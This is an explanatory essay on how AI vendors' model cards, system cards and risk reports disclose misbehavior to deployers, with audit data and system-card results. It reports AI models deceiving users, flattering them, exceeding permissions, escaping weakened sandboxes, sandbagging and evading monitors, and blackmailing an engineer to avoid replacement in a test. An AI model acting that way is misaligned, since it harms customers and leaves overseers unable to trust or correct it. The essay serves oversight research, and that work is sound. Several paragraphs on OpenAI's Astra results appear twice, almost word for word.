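# Do AI vendors' disclosure documents tell deployers how a model may misbehave?

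## What do AI vendors tell deployers, and when does a warning inform?

Companies that develop AI models usually publish documents describing what a model is for, how it did in tests and what can go wrong when people use it. A vendor is a company that develops a model and supplies it to others, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work. A disclosure document is any document in which a vendor describes a product's properties and risks to outsiders.

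Suppose an online furniture shop wants an automated agent to answer its customers. It buys access to a language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the order database and lets it pay refunds of up to $100. Before customers use the agent, the shop, which is the deployer, would like to know how it may misbehave. Will the agent tell a customer that a refund has gone out when it has not? Will it agree that the warranty covers water damage because the customer insists? Will it pay a $400 refund in four parts to get around the limit? If it does none of these things during a two-week trial, will it do any of them later?

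The vendor is probably in the best position to tell deployers how a model may misbehave, but its incentives are mixed. A frank warning helps deployers use the model well, while a vague one puts off fewer buyers and still lets the vendor argue later that it gave a warning.

### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

A model card is a structured summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release one with each trained model. They suggested a record of one or two pages, with sections on the model's details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, test and training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. They took the idea for the entry on unsuitable uses from warning labels on food and toys. Their intended readers included software developers, organisations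 deciding whether to adopt a model, policymakers and people affected by a model's outputs.

One of the sample cards from Mitchell and colleagues describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card rules out using the program to detect emotions, and its test results show that the program wrongly labels older men as smiling much more often than it does other groups. Somebody building a photo app could act on this information. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits.

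The format suited small models with one job, but it is less suited to general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety tests.

Large vendors now mostly report such tests in a system card, a longer release document that covers safety tests and safeguards for a model as deployed. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, trace the concept to Meta, which argued that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. They repeat the common comparison of a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. Taken literally, a system card should describe the whole system, including the data and product around the model.

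Vendors use the term "system card" more loosely than that. Meta has published 22 system cards that explain to ordinary users how, for example, Instagram ranks what they see. The AI Research Center notes in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered a product with several models and a router that chose between them, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term for a document about a model's capabilities, safety tests and release. Anthropic also lists its system cards under "Model cards" on its pages for developers. Google publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose. None of these documents can describe the furniture shop's agent, because the shop built everything except the model itself.

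The vendor writes the system card and publishes it around the time of the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, covers catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests and the model's behavior as an agent, which Anthropic tested without the extra safeguards it adds in production. Outsiders sometimes contribute, as when METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, drafted a summary of its findings for the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

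It is less clear who vendors write these cards for. In the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic offered the document "for transparency and informational purposes" and left the rules on permitted use to its usage policy and terms of service. It added that the information "may be relevant to users' understanding of model behavior". This cautious wording suggests that deployers are one audience among several.

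A risk report is a periodic document in which a vendor makes its case for how large the severe risks from its models are. Anthropic published a pilot in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from models acting on their own to be very low but "not fully negligible". The company released an internal review and a review by METR alongside it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) made regular risk reports part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

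Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. Anthropic may redact passages to meet legal duties or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. It has to seek a full outside review if a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that readers of the public version cannot judge the conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the policy, can also request an outside review of all or part of a report at any other time, though the results may stay private.

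The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but Anthropic is not really writing for a furniture shop. The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean things like existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from use outside the company is unlikely compared with harm from use inside it. Catastrophic risk could be low even if the shop's agent overpaid refunds every day.

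Drug package inserts and the risk-factor sections of company filings are useful comparisons because both are older kinds of mandatory warning that researchers have studied for decades. A package insert, also called a label, is a drug's official prescribing information, which the manufacturer drafts and the US Food and Drug Administration approves. It lists the drug's uses, doses and side effects, with a boxed warning at the top for some of the gravest dangers. In the risk-factor section of a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company warns investors about what could harm its business. Meaningful warnings can protect the company from lawsuits if a forecast turns out wrong.

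### Which facts matter

The shop wanted to know alignment-relevant facts about its agent, meaning facts about whether a model does what its users and developers intend. Anthropic (2026), in the plain-language summaries on its Transparency Hub, similarly defines alignment risk as the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. A deployer would want that definition to include its own intentions as well as the vendor's.

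Deception is the most obvious case, as when the agent reports a refund it never paid. Another is flattery of users, as in the agreeable answer about water damage. Anthropic looked for both in Claude Sonnet 5.5 by running about 4,100 simulated sessions and having another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including lies, flattery and claims to have finished unfinished work. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, on seven of the eight.

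Splitting a refund to dodge the limit is an action beyond permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four real occasions with higher stakes, when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. These examples fit slightly imperfectly, because the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Still, a deployer whose own instructions contain mistakes would want to know what a model does when its instructions are wrong.

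The shop worries that the model may behave differently in its two-week trial than in live use. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and if it then behaves better, the trial will look too good. In one audit, Anthropic's automated judge scored Claude Mythos 5.2 as treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The objection seems fair from a deployer's point of view, because the shop needs to know how much worse live behavior might be, which the 43% figure doesn't measure.

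Accuracy scores don't measure honesty. A model can be wrong without intending to mislead, and it can give a wrong answer when it knows the right one. Anthropic tests accuracy and honesty separately. On factual questions in 41 subjects, Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones. On MASK, a test that checks whether a model will say something it believes is false when pressed, Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs less often than Sonnet 5. A buyer who looked only at the number of right answers would have missed that decline.

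Misuse by people is also a separate matter. When Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a set of 61 forbidden requests, such as requests to write malware, the model refused 84.3% of the time. That figure describes how the model responds to other people's bad intentions. Instructions that an attacker hides in an email fall somewhere in between, because the attacker turns the agent against the person it works for. A shop whose agent reads customers' emails should also look at the results of tests for such attacks, though they will not show what the agent does when nobody is attacking it.

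### Four conditions

A disclosure document informs a deployer about how a model may misbehave only if the vendor knows about the behavior and writes it down, and the deployer finds the warning, understands it and can act on it. If any of these conditions fails, the deployer is no better off than without the document.

Vendors do not always know how their own models behave. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026. It came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, so no document from the months in between could have described it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, but few deployers could check a model on that scale.

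A vendor's interests affect what it discloses. Some omissions have good reasons, such as keeping attackers from learning a weakness. But readers can't distinguish a result the vendor withheld from a test it never ran, and *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* sensibly asks vendors to mark the difference.

The deployer then has to find the relevant passage and understand it. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results. Recurring problems included results scattered across several documents and technical language that non-experts could not follow. Length can also lead to overwarning, which means listing so many possible harms that the important ones are hard to find. Short summaries help. Those on Anthropic's Transparency Hub give section numbers, so a reader with one question can go straight to the right part of a long card.

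Finally, the reader needs to be able to act on the fact. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider the list of known limitations perhaps the most actionable part of a system card, because a business can respond by adding guardrails or having a person check outputs before they take effect. The shop could have its payment software cap the total refunded to each customer, so that splitting a refund doesn't get around the cap. Some figures are harder to use. Anthropic cautions that its scores for misleading behavior are most useful for comparing models, because it scores each behavior even in sessions where that behavior is unlikely to come up. The shop can use the scores to choose between Claude models, but not to estimate how many of its customers will be told something false.

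### How far a warning should move a reader

A reader can find a warning, understand it and still have learned nothing. Some numbers make this easier to see, all of them invented.

Suppose the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that the model it is considering often exceeds its permissions. Out of 100 such models, it would expect 20 to do so. It then reads on the model's card that the model may sometimes take actions the user did not intend. Every vendor prints that sentence on every card, so it appears on the cards of the 20 bad models and the other 80. The chance that this model is one of the bad ones is still 20%.

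Now suppose the card also gives a test result: the model overstepped its permissions in a large share of trials. Vendors report a result like that for 80% of the models that often exceed their permissions and for 10% of the rest. That makes 16 of the 20 bad models and 8 of the 80 others. Of the 24 models with such a result, 16 are bad, so the chance rises to two thirds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

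(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

The ratio between the two reporting rates, here eight to one, determines how much the shop's estimate changes. For the sentence on every card, the ratio is one to one, so the estimate stays the same. If vendors printed that sentence for all of the bad models and 90% of the others, the estimate would rise only from 20% to just under 22%.

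The absence of a bad result can also be informative, since only 4 of the 76 models without one (about 5%) are bad. But the shop can rely on that figure only if it trusts vendors to run the test and publish bad results at the assumed rates.

The difference can change whether the shop should hire staff to approve refunds, which the sentence on every card could not do. Suppose a model that often exceeds its permissions would cost the shop $100,000 a year, and paying staff to approve every refund would cost $30,000 and prevent the whole loss. If the chance of having such a model is 20%, the expected loss is $20,000, and the shop should not hire the staff. If the chance is two thirds, the expected loss is about $67,000, and the shop should hire them.

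Yet the sentence was true of all 100 models. A warning can be true and still give the reader no information about the particular product. Wording that would be equally true of many products or companies is boilerplate. Researchers who study SEC filings measure its opposite, the naming of particular things, with a ratio they call specificity. A shop owner who had never heard that AI agents overstep their permissions would still learn something about agents in general from the boilerplate sentence, but would have no more reason than before to avoid this model or to watch it more closely than another.

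## How complete are AI disclosure documents?

The easiest part of a warning to audit is probably whether the vendor mentions the behavior at all. An auditor lists the facts that vendors ought to disclose and counts how many each vendor does disclose. Researchers have run several such audits and mostly agree that vendors write more about what a model can do than about what can go wrong with it. They agree much less about which vendors are the most open.

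### Thirteen companies and a hundred indicators

The best-known audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model that can serve many purposes.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator on which it disclosed enough. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data and electricity, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

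Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Seven companies had submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public sources with some help from an AI agent. All 13 companies could then dispute their scores or point to further disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into the Index.

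The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the researchers, reports this as a decline but notes that the criteria had changed. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team added 55 and reworked the other 36, making some stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

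The set of companies scored also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time, and none of them scores above 32 on the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without these four, the average would have been about 49 and the drop roughly half as large. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%.

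Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4. But the two averages can't show how much less open the typical vendor became, because they come from different tests of different companies.

The total is not the most useful number for a deployer anyway, since a company earns as much for disclosing its water use as for publishing the results of its risk tests. The scores on three safety topics are more relevant:

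| Company and model | Risks | Mitigations | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| xAI (Grok 3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 32% | 37% | 43% |

Alibaba and Midjourney also scored zero on all three. Google ranked above OpenAI overall but scored lower on each of these topics, so a buyer who compared their total scores would have been misled about which company did better on them.

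Even these scores don't reveal much about misbehavior. A company can earn risk points by listing the risks it considered or naming the outsiders who tested the model. Nine of the 13 companies published a list of risks, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Twelve published capability results. Wan and colleagues attribute this difference to incentives, since good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

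The monitoring indicators mostly concern procedures, such as whether the company pays people who find flaws and whether it summarises user feedback. Even if a vendor had a perfect score on them, the furniture shop might still not know how often its agent will falsely report that it has paid a refund.

Companies did better on four indicators that include how they want the model to behave, averaging 67%. xAI earned three of those four points, and ten of its 14 points overall came from indicators about how it released the model, how the model should behave and what customers may use it for. Vendors seem more willing to publish what they intend for a model than the results of checking whether it meets those intentions.

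The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which is mildly encouraging for deployers. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues put in the same category, scored only 39.

### Why xAI came near the top of another audit

A second audit, also from December 2025, reached a very different result for xAI. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the public documentation of 50 models without asking the vendors for anything. For each item on their checklist, a program searched the web for relevant passages and gave them to three language models, which each labelled the item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The audit used the majority label and cost less than $3 in total.

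The items have different weights that total 100 points. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points and "critical risk", which includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, is worth 20. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

Documents for the 50 models could earn up to four points per model on each of deception, hallucination (the invention of false facts) and child safety, or 200 points per item. They lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucination and 116 (58%) on child safety. Mamirov and colleagues present these as some of the largest gaps. If the labels are right, most documentation contains little or nothing about whether the model deceives people.

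The ranking of gaps depends on how the items are weighted, though. Flattery of users is worth two points, so even if no vendor had mentioned it, the 50 models would have lost only 100 points in total, too few to place it among the top three gaps. Deception and flattery together are worth six points out of 100, so a vendor could omit both and still score 94. No item covers an agent that exceeds its permissions.

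The two scales' different choices of topics partly explain how xAI could score 14 on one and about 80 on the other, and they explain much of the difference between Anthropic's scores. Anthropic earned at most three of the Index's 34 points for the resources behind its model, which greatly lowered its Index score. The Atlas gives much more weight to safety tests, about which Anthropic publishes a lot.

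But this can't fully explain xAI's scores, because xAI earned no points in the Index for risks or mitigations. Safety evaluation, critical risk and mitigation make up 49 points in the Atlas, so a vendor that disclosed nothing on them could score at most 51. xAI scored 80, so it must have received credit in the Atlas for safety disclosures that Wan and colleagues either did not see or did not accept.

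The dates suggest that the Index did not assess the xAI model card that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed. The Index covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which for xAI was Grok 3. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025. They describe it as concentrating on refusals, resistance to attacks and knowledge that could be used for harm. These topics carry a lot of weight in the Atlas.

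The standard of proof also differed. In the Index, people judged whether a disclosure met a written definition. Wan and colleagues also tested an AI agent as a researcher on the six companies that had sent no report. On average, the agent found relevant material that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. The Atlas's pipeline is fully automatic, so nobody removes such passages. Its creators ran it on several kinds of model to show that it handles different formats, but that test did not compare its labels with an expert's.

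Some of xAI's 80% may therefore reflect generous scoring. The newer card probably matters more, but the published results don't show how much each factor contributed. It would help if both teams scored the same documents.

A completeness score measures how well a set of documents matches a list of items, so searching more documents can change the score even if the vendor discloses nothing new. *ES-Trace* (2026), which audited disclosures about the ethical sourcing of data and labor for 26 code-writing models, found no evidence for 55% of the items when it searched only the model cards. The figure fell to 34% after the search expanded to related documents such as technical papers, where vendors had disclosed a good deal of the missing information.

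An auditor who gives credit for anything a vendor has published anywhere measures what a very persistent reader could find. A good result therefore reflects well on the vendor but is less reassuring for a deployer who has only an afternoon to read.

### Models that anyone can download

Many deployers download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it themselves instead of buying access to a large vendor's model. They usually get it from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and describe each one on a model card.

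The first large study of these cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used data from October 2022. It found almost 75,000 models on the site, of which 32,111 had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without a card were rarely downloaded. Keyword searches for the standard sections found that about 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The share with a limitations section was also falling over time.

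Nearly all popular open-weight models now have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them and safety-specific fields for 376, or about 75%.

They also searched the documentation for keywords in 12 risk categories from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The documentation mentioned information security for 288 models (58%); chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256 (51%); and harmful bias for 183 (37%). The other nine categories, including hallucination and data privacy, were less common.

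The share of popular cards that discuss weapons of mass destruction is probably less than half. A single keyword is enough for a card to count, and the keywords for that category include every word that begins with "capabilit". The list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability", so a card that mentions its model's multilingual capabilities would count as covering both subjects. The true figures must be lower, perhaps by a lot. None of the 12 categories is about a model that deceives its user or acts without permission.

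Chae and colleagues report that the cards' safety sections frequently rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". These sections leave out how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw and what kind of pressure makes the safeguards fail. Chae and colleagues don't give the percentage of safety sections that rely on such disclaimers, which is the figure a deployer would most want.

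Among the 100 most-downloaded models of 2022, 39% of model cards had a limitations section, and 89.2% of those sections contained a disclaimer, for example that the model is not intended for production use. About half of the sections also discussed limitations of the data, and about half discussed limitations of the model, so the disclaimer was often not the only content. Across all cards with a limitations section, only 11.6% of the sections had a disclaimer. Liang and colleagues think developers add disclaimers because anyone can easily download and use a model.

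The two studies seem to contradict each other on whether popular models are better documented. In 2022 the cards of the top 100 models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and were more than twice as likely to have a limitations section. But Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords a card contained.

Both studies can be right, because the newer one looked only within the top 500. A popular model is likely to have a better card than an obscure one, but among popular models the number of downloads doesn't predict the card's quality. The developer's identity is a better guide. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety keywords, while those of Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Even among popular models, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only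 12 of the 18 cards it examined.

Good documentation may also make a model more popular. Liang and colleagues tested this by writing detailed model cards of about 600 words each for 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. They added the cards in two batches a week apart and tracked downloads for three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models that they left unchanged as a comparison group. Downloads rose by 29% in the batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in the comparison group.

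The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This seems unconvincing because the holiday also fell within three weeks of the smaller batch's new cards, and the comparison models were exposed to it too. Together, the results are weak evidence that a card attracts users.

The experiment compared a detailed card with almost no card. It did not compare a card that admits bad test results with one that omits them, so its results are not evidence about frank warnings.

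### Vague entries and harmless gaps

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, show how much a completeness score can depend on the rule for counting an item as present. They used a tool that turns a model's page into a standard inventory, called an AI bill of materials, and scores how complete the inventory is. Across 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, the tool found an entry on limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%.

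Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but the researchers found that only 211 of the descriptions (about 0.2%) had real content rather than placeholder text. The overall scores also depend on what is counted. No model scored below 46.6 out of 100, partly because every inventory earned full marks for items such as its own serial number.

Some auditors grade how thoroughly the documents cover a topic. In a separate review of 100 Hugging Face model cards, Mamirov and colleagues found that about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, but often only superficially. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, checked ten cards against requirements drawn largely from 26 AI ethics guidelines. Six of the cards included an assessment of the risks of using the model, but only one explained any measures for reducing harm. The sample is small and probably makes model cards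 look better than they typically are, because five of the ten came from a set that earlier studies had praised.

Grading entries on depth identifies placeholders and one-line disclaimers, but not long boilerplate. A vendor could write three careful paragraphs, with examples, about why language models sometimes tell users what they want to hear, and a grader could reasonably call the entry detailed even if it contained nothing about the vendor's own model.

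Gaps are just as hard to interpret, because the information is sometimes there under a name that the auditor did not expect. The 100 cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information. A program that looks for standard headings will record some of these sections as missing, and a hurried reader may do the same.

Vendors sometimes leave out information because they have nothing to disclose. In the Index's 2024 edition, several companies gained points on the human labor behind their training data by explaining that they did not use any. Until then, they had scored zero, the same as a company hiding bad working conditions. A vendor may also lack the information itself. IBM and Writer disclosed that they don't have data from their customers on how much they use the models or for what. The 2025 rules generally give credit to a company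 that admits such a gap and names who could fill it, which seems like a sensible way to distinguish ignorance from secrecy.

Some questions don't apply to every model. For example, a program that detects smiles doesn't need to be tested for deception. The 50 models in the Atlas include vision models as well as chatbots, so some of the 148 points that vendors lost on deception may have been for models that could not deceive anyone.

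The overview gives the ratio between the two models but no count of flags. If Sol drew a serious flag on one task in 50, then Astra drew one on about one in 100, and the shop should probably have a person check the agent's work. The shop might reasonably skip that check if Sol's rate was one in 5,000. The ratio is more useful to a business that already runs Sol and knows how much trouble it causes.

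OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it "significantly less likely" than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorized transactions. This is very close to what the shop wants to know, but the overview doesn't give the size of the difference. OpenAI does publish figures for both models on some other tests. In one set of attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content, the share resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. These figures only cover attacks on the agent, but a shop whose agent reads customers' emails can use them.

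Both vendors disclose some things that don't help sales. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert something it knows is false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. The deployer writes those instructions, so this dishonesty serves the deployer and works against its customers. If the shop told Mythos 5.1 that every sofa was handmade, the model might repeat the claim even if it had good evidence to the contrary.

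Anthropic also discloses that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. The company rates the incident low in severity. A deployer can learn from this single incident that the behavior is possible, but not how often it happens.

OpenAI's most worrying disclosure concerns sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. In the card, as quoted by the AI news outlet Transformer, OpenAI admits that it would probably not catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, reported being "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, so the results show that Astra can do this, but not how often it does so unprompted.

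## What do system cards say about how leading models misbehave?

An auditor can give a vendor full marks for covering deception without learning how often its model deceives people. Deployers have to look for that in the test results. The largest vendors now publish many of these, including some unflattering ones, but the figures come from different tests and count different things. Few of the tests resemble a deployment such as handling refunds for a furniture shop.

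The shop asked whether the model deceives, flatters, exceeds its permissions, or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Vendors cover these four subjects very unevenly.

### Two cards from the same week

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is dated September 1, 2026. Two days later came OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies begin with a summary of a few pages, which is probably as far as most deployers get. The summaries cover the shop's four subjects as follows:

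| Subject | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it finished a task | Less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and able to hide deliberate underperformance when pushed to |
| Flattery | Nothing | Nothing |
| Actions beyond permission | Worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | About half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol |
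| Behavior in tests | Nothing in the summary, though a later section covers the model's awareness of graders | A warning that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results show |

Anthropic's 0.01% figure comes from monitoring the model's use inside the company. In rare cases, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic adds that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is somewhat reassuring, but a shop still loses money if its agent overpays a refund to please a customer.

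The figure is also a rate per completion, a single model output, and an agent may produce many completions in one task. If the shop's agent handled 1,000 conversations a week with ten completions in each, a rate of 0.01% would mean it worked around a restriction about once a week. Anthropic's staff use the model for different work, so the shop's true rate could be much higher or lower. The figure also leaves out any cases the monitoring missed.

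OpenAI's figure comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. The overview gives the ratio between the two models but not the number of flags. If Sol received a serious flag on one task in 50, then Astra received one on about one task in 100, and the shop should probably have a person check the agent's work. If Sol received one on only one task in 5,000, the shop might reasonably skip that check. The ratio is more useful to a business that already runs Sol and knows how much trouble it causes.

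The overview comes very close to what the shop wants to know when it reports that OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it "significantly less likely" than Sol to take harmful actions such as unauthorized transactions. It doesn't give the size of the difference. For some other tests, OpenAI publishes both figures being compared. In one set of attacks that hide malicious instructions in outside content, the model's rate of resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

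Both vendors disclose some things that don't help sales. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert something it knows is false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Deployers write those instructions, so the model would be deceiving customers on the deployer's behalf. If the shop told Mythos 5.1 to say that every sofa was handmade, the model might do so even if it knew the claim was false.

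Anthropic also discloses that an external tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The company rates the incident low in severity. Deployers can learn from one incident that the behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs.

OpenAI's most worrying disclosure is about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. In the system card, as quoted by the AI news outlet Transformer, OpenAI admits that it would probably not catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Transformer also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra already does this on safety tasks it dislikes. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so the results show that the model can do this but not how often it does so unprompted.

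Neither summary mentions flattery, and the Mythos 5.1 card's contents list has no heading for it. Anthropic tests for it, as the Sonnet 5.5 results showed, but a reader of the Mythos card would have to guess that it belongs under a heading like "Misleading users". This gap matters to a shop whose agent may agree with whatever a customer insists on.

xAI gave flattery more prominence in its card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The reasoning version of the model was dishonest on 49% of questions in the MASK honesty test, compared with 43% for Grok 4. In a separate test of flattery, the rate rose from 7% to 19%. So xAI published specific rates that had got worse from one model to the next. They are also a year old, and xAI has since released Grok 4.6.

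Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in the same week as Astra. Both companies scored low on risk disclosure in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but those scores are too old to establish how much either company now discloses about misbehavior.

### Blackmail in 84% of trials

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, was an early example of frank disclosure. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of trials even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values.

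Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Deployers therefore had no reason to expect blackmail in 84% of their own uses of the model. But the result made it harder to believe that a model would never act against the people it worked for, and it gave businesses a reason to be cautious about letting an agent both read private email and send messages unsupervised.

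By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had never resorted to blackmail in its evaluation of this kind. The result is encouraging about blackmail, but the test no longer distinguishes between recent Claude models. It is also now famous, so a new model might well recognise it.

The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes less dramatic failures that a deployer is much more likely to meet. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of 886 real sessions inside the company, with six recurring patterns of failure and five detailed case studies. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, presented guesses as facts and bypassed safety restrictions without considering why they existed. A manager could use that description to instruct staff to check whether the agent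 ran the test it mentions and to ask where a figure came from.

The same card reports how often Fable 5 summarises code dishonestly. In one test, it gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). A software company still using Sonnet 4.6 would have had a good reason to switch, or at least to stop trusting its summaries.

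### The sandbox result for Mythos 5.2

Businesses often run AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what an agent can open, use or connect to. Anthropic tests what its models do if the sandbox has a flaw. In November 2026, the security news site Help Net Security reported the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which came out five months before Mythos 5.2.

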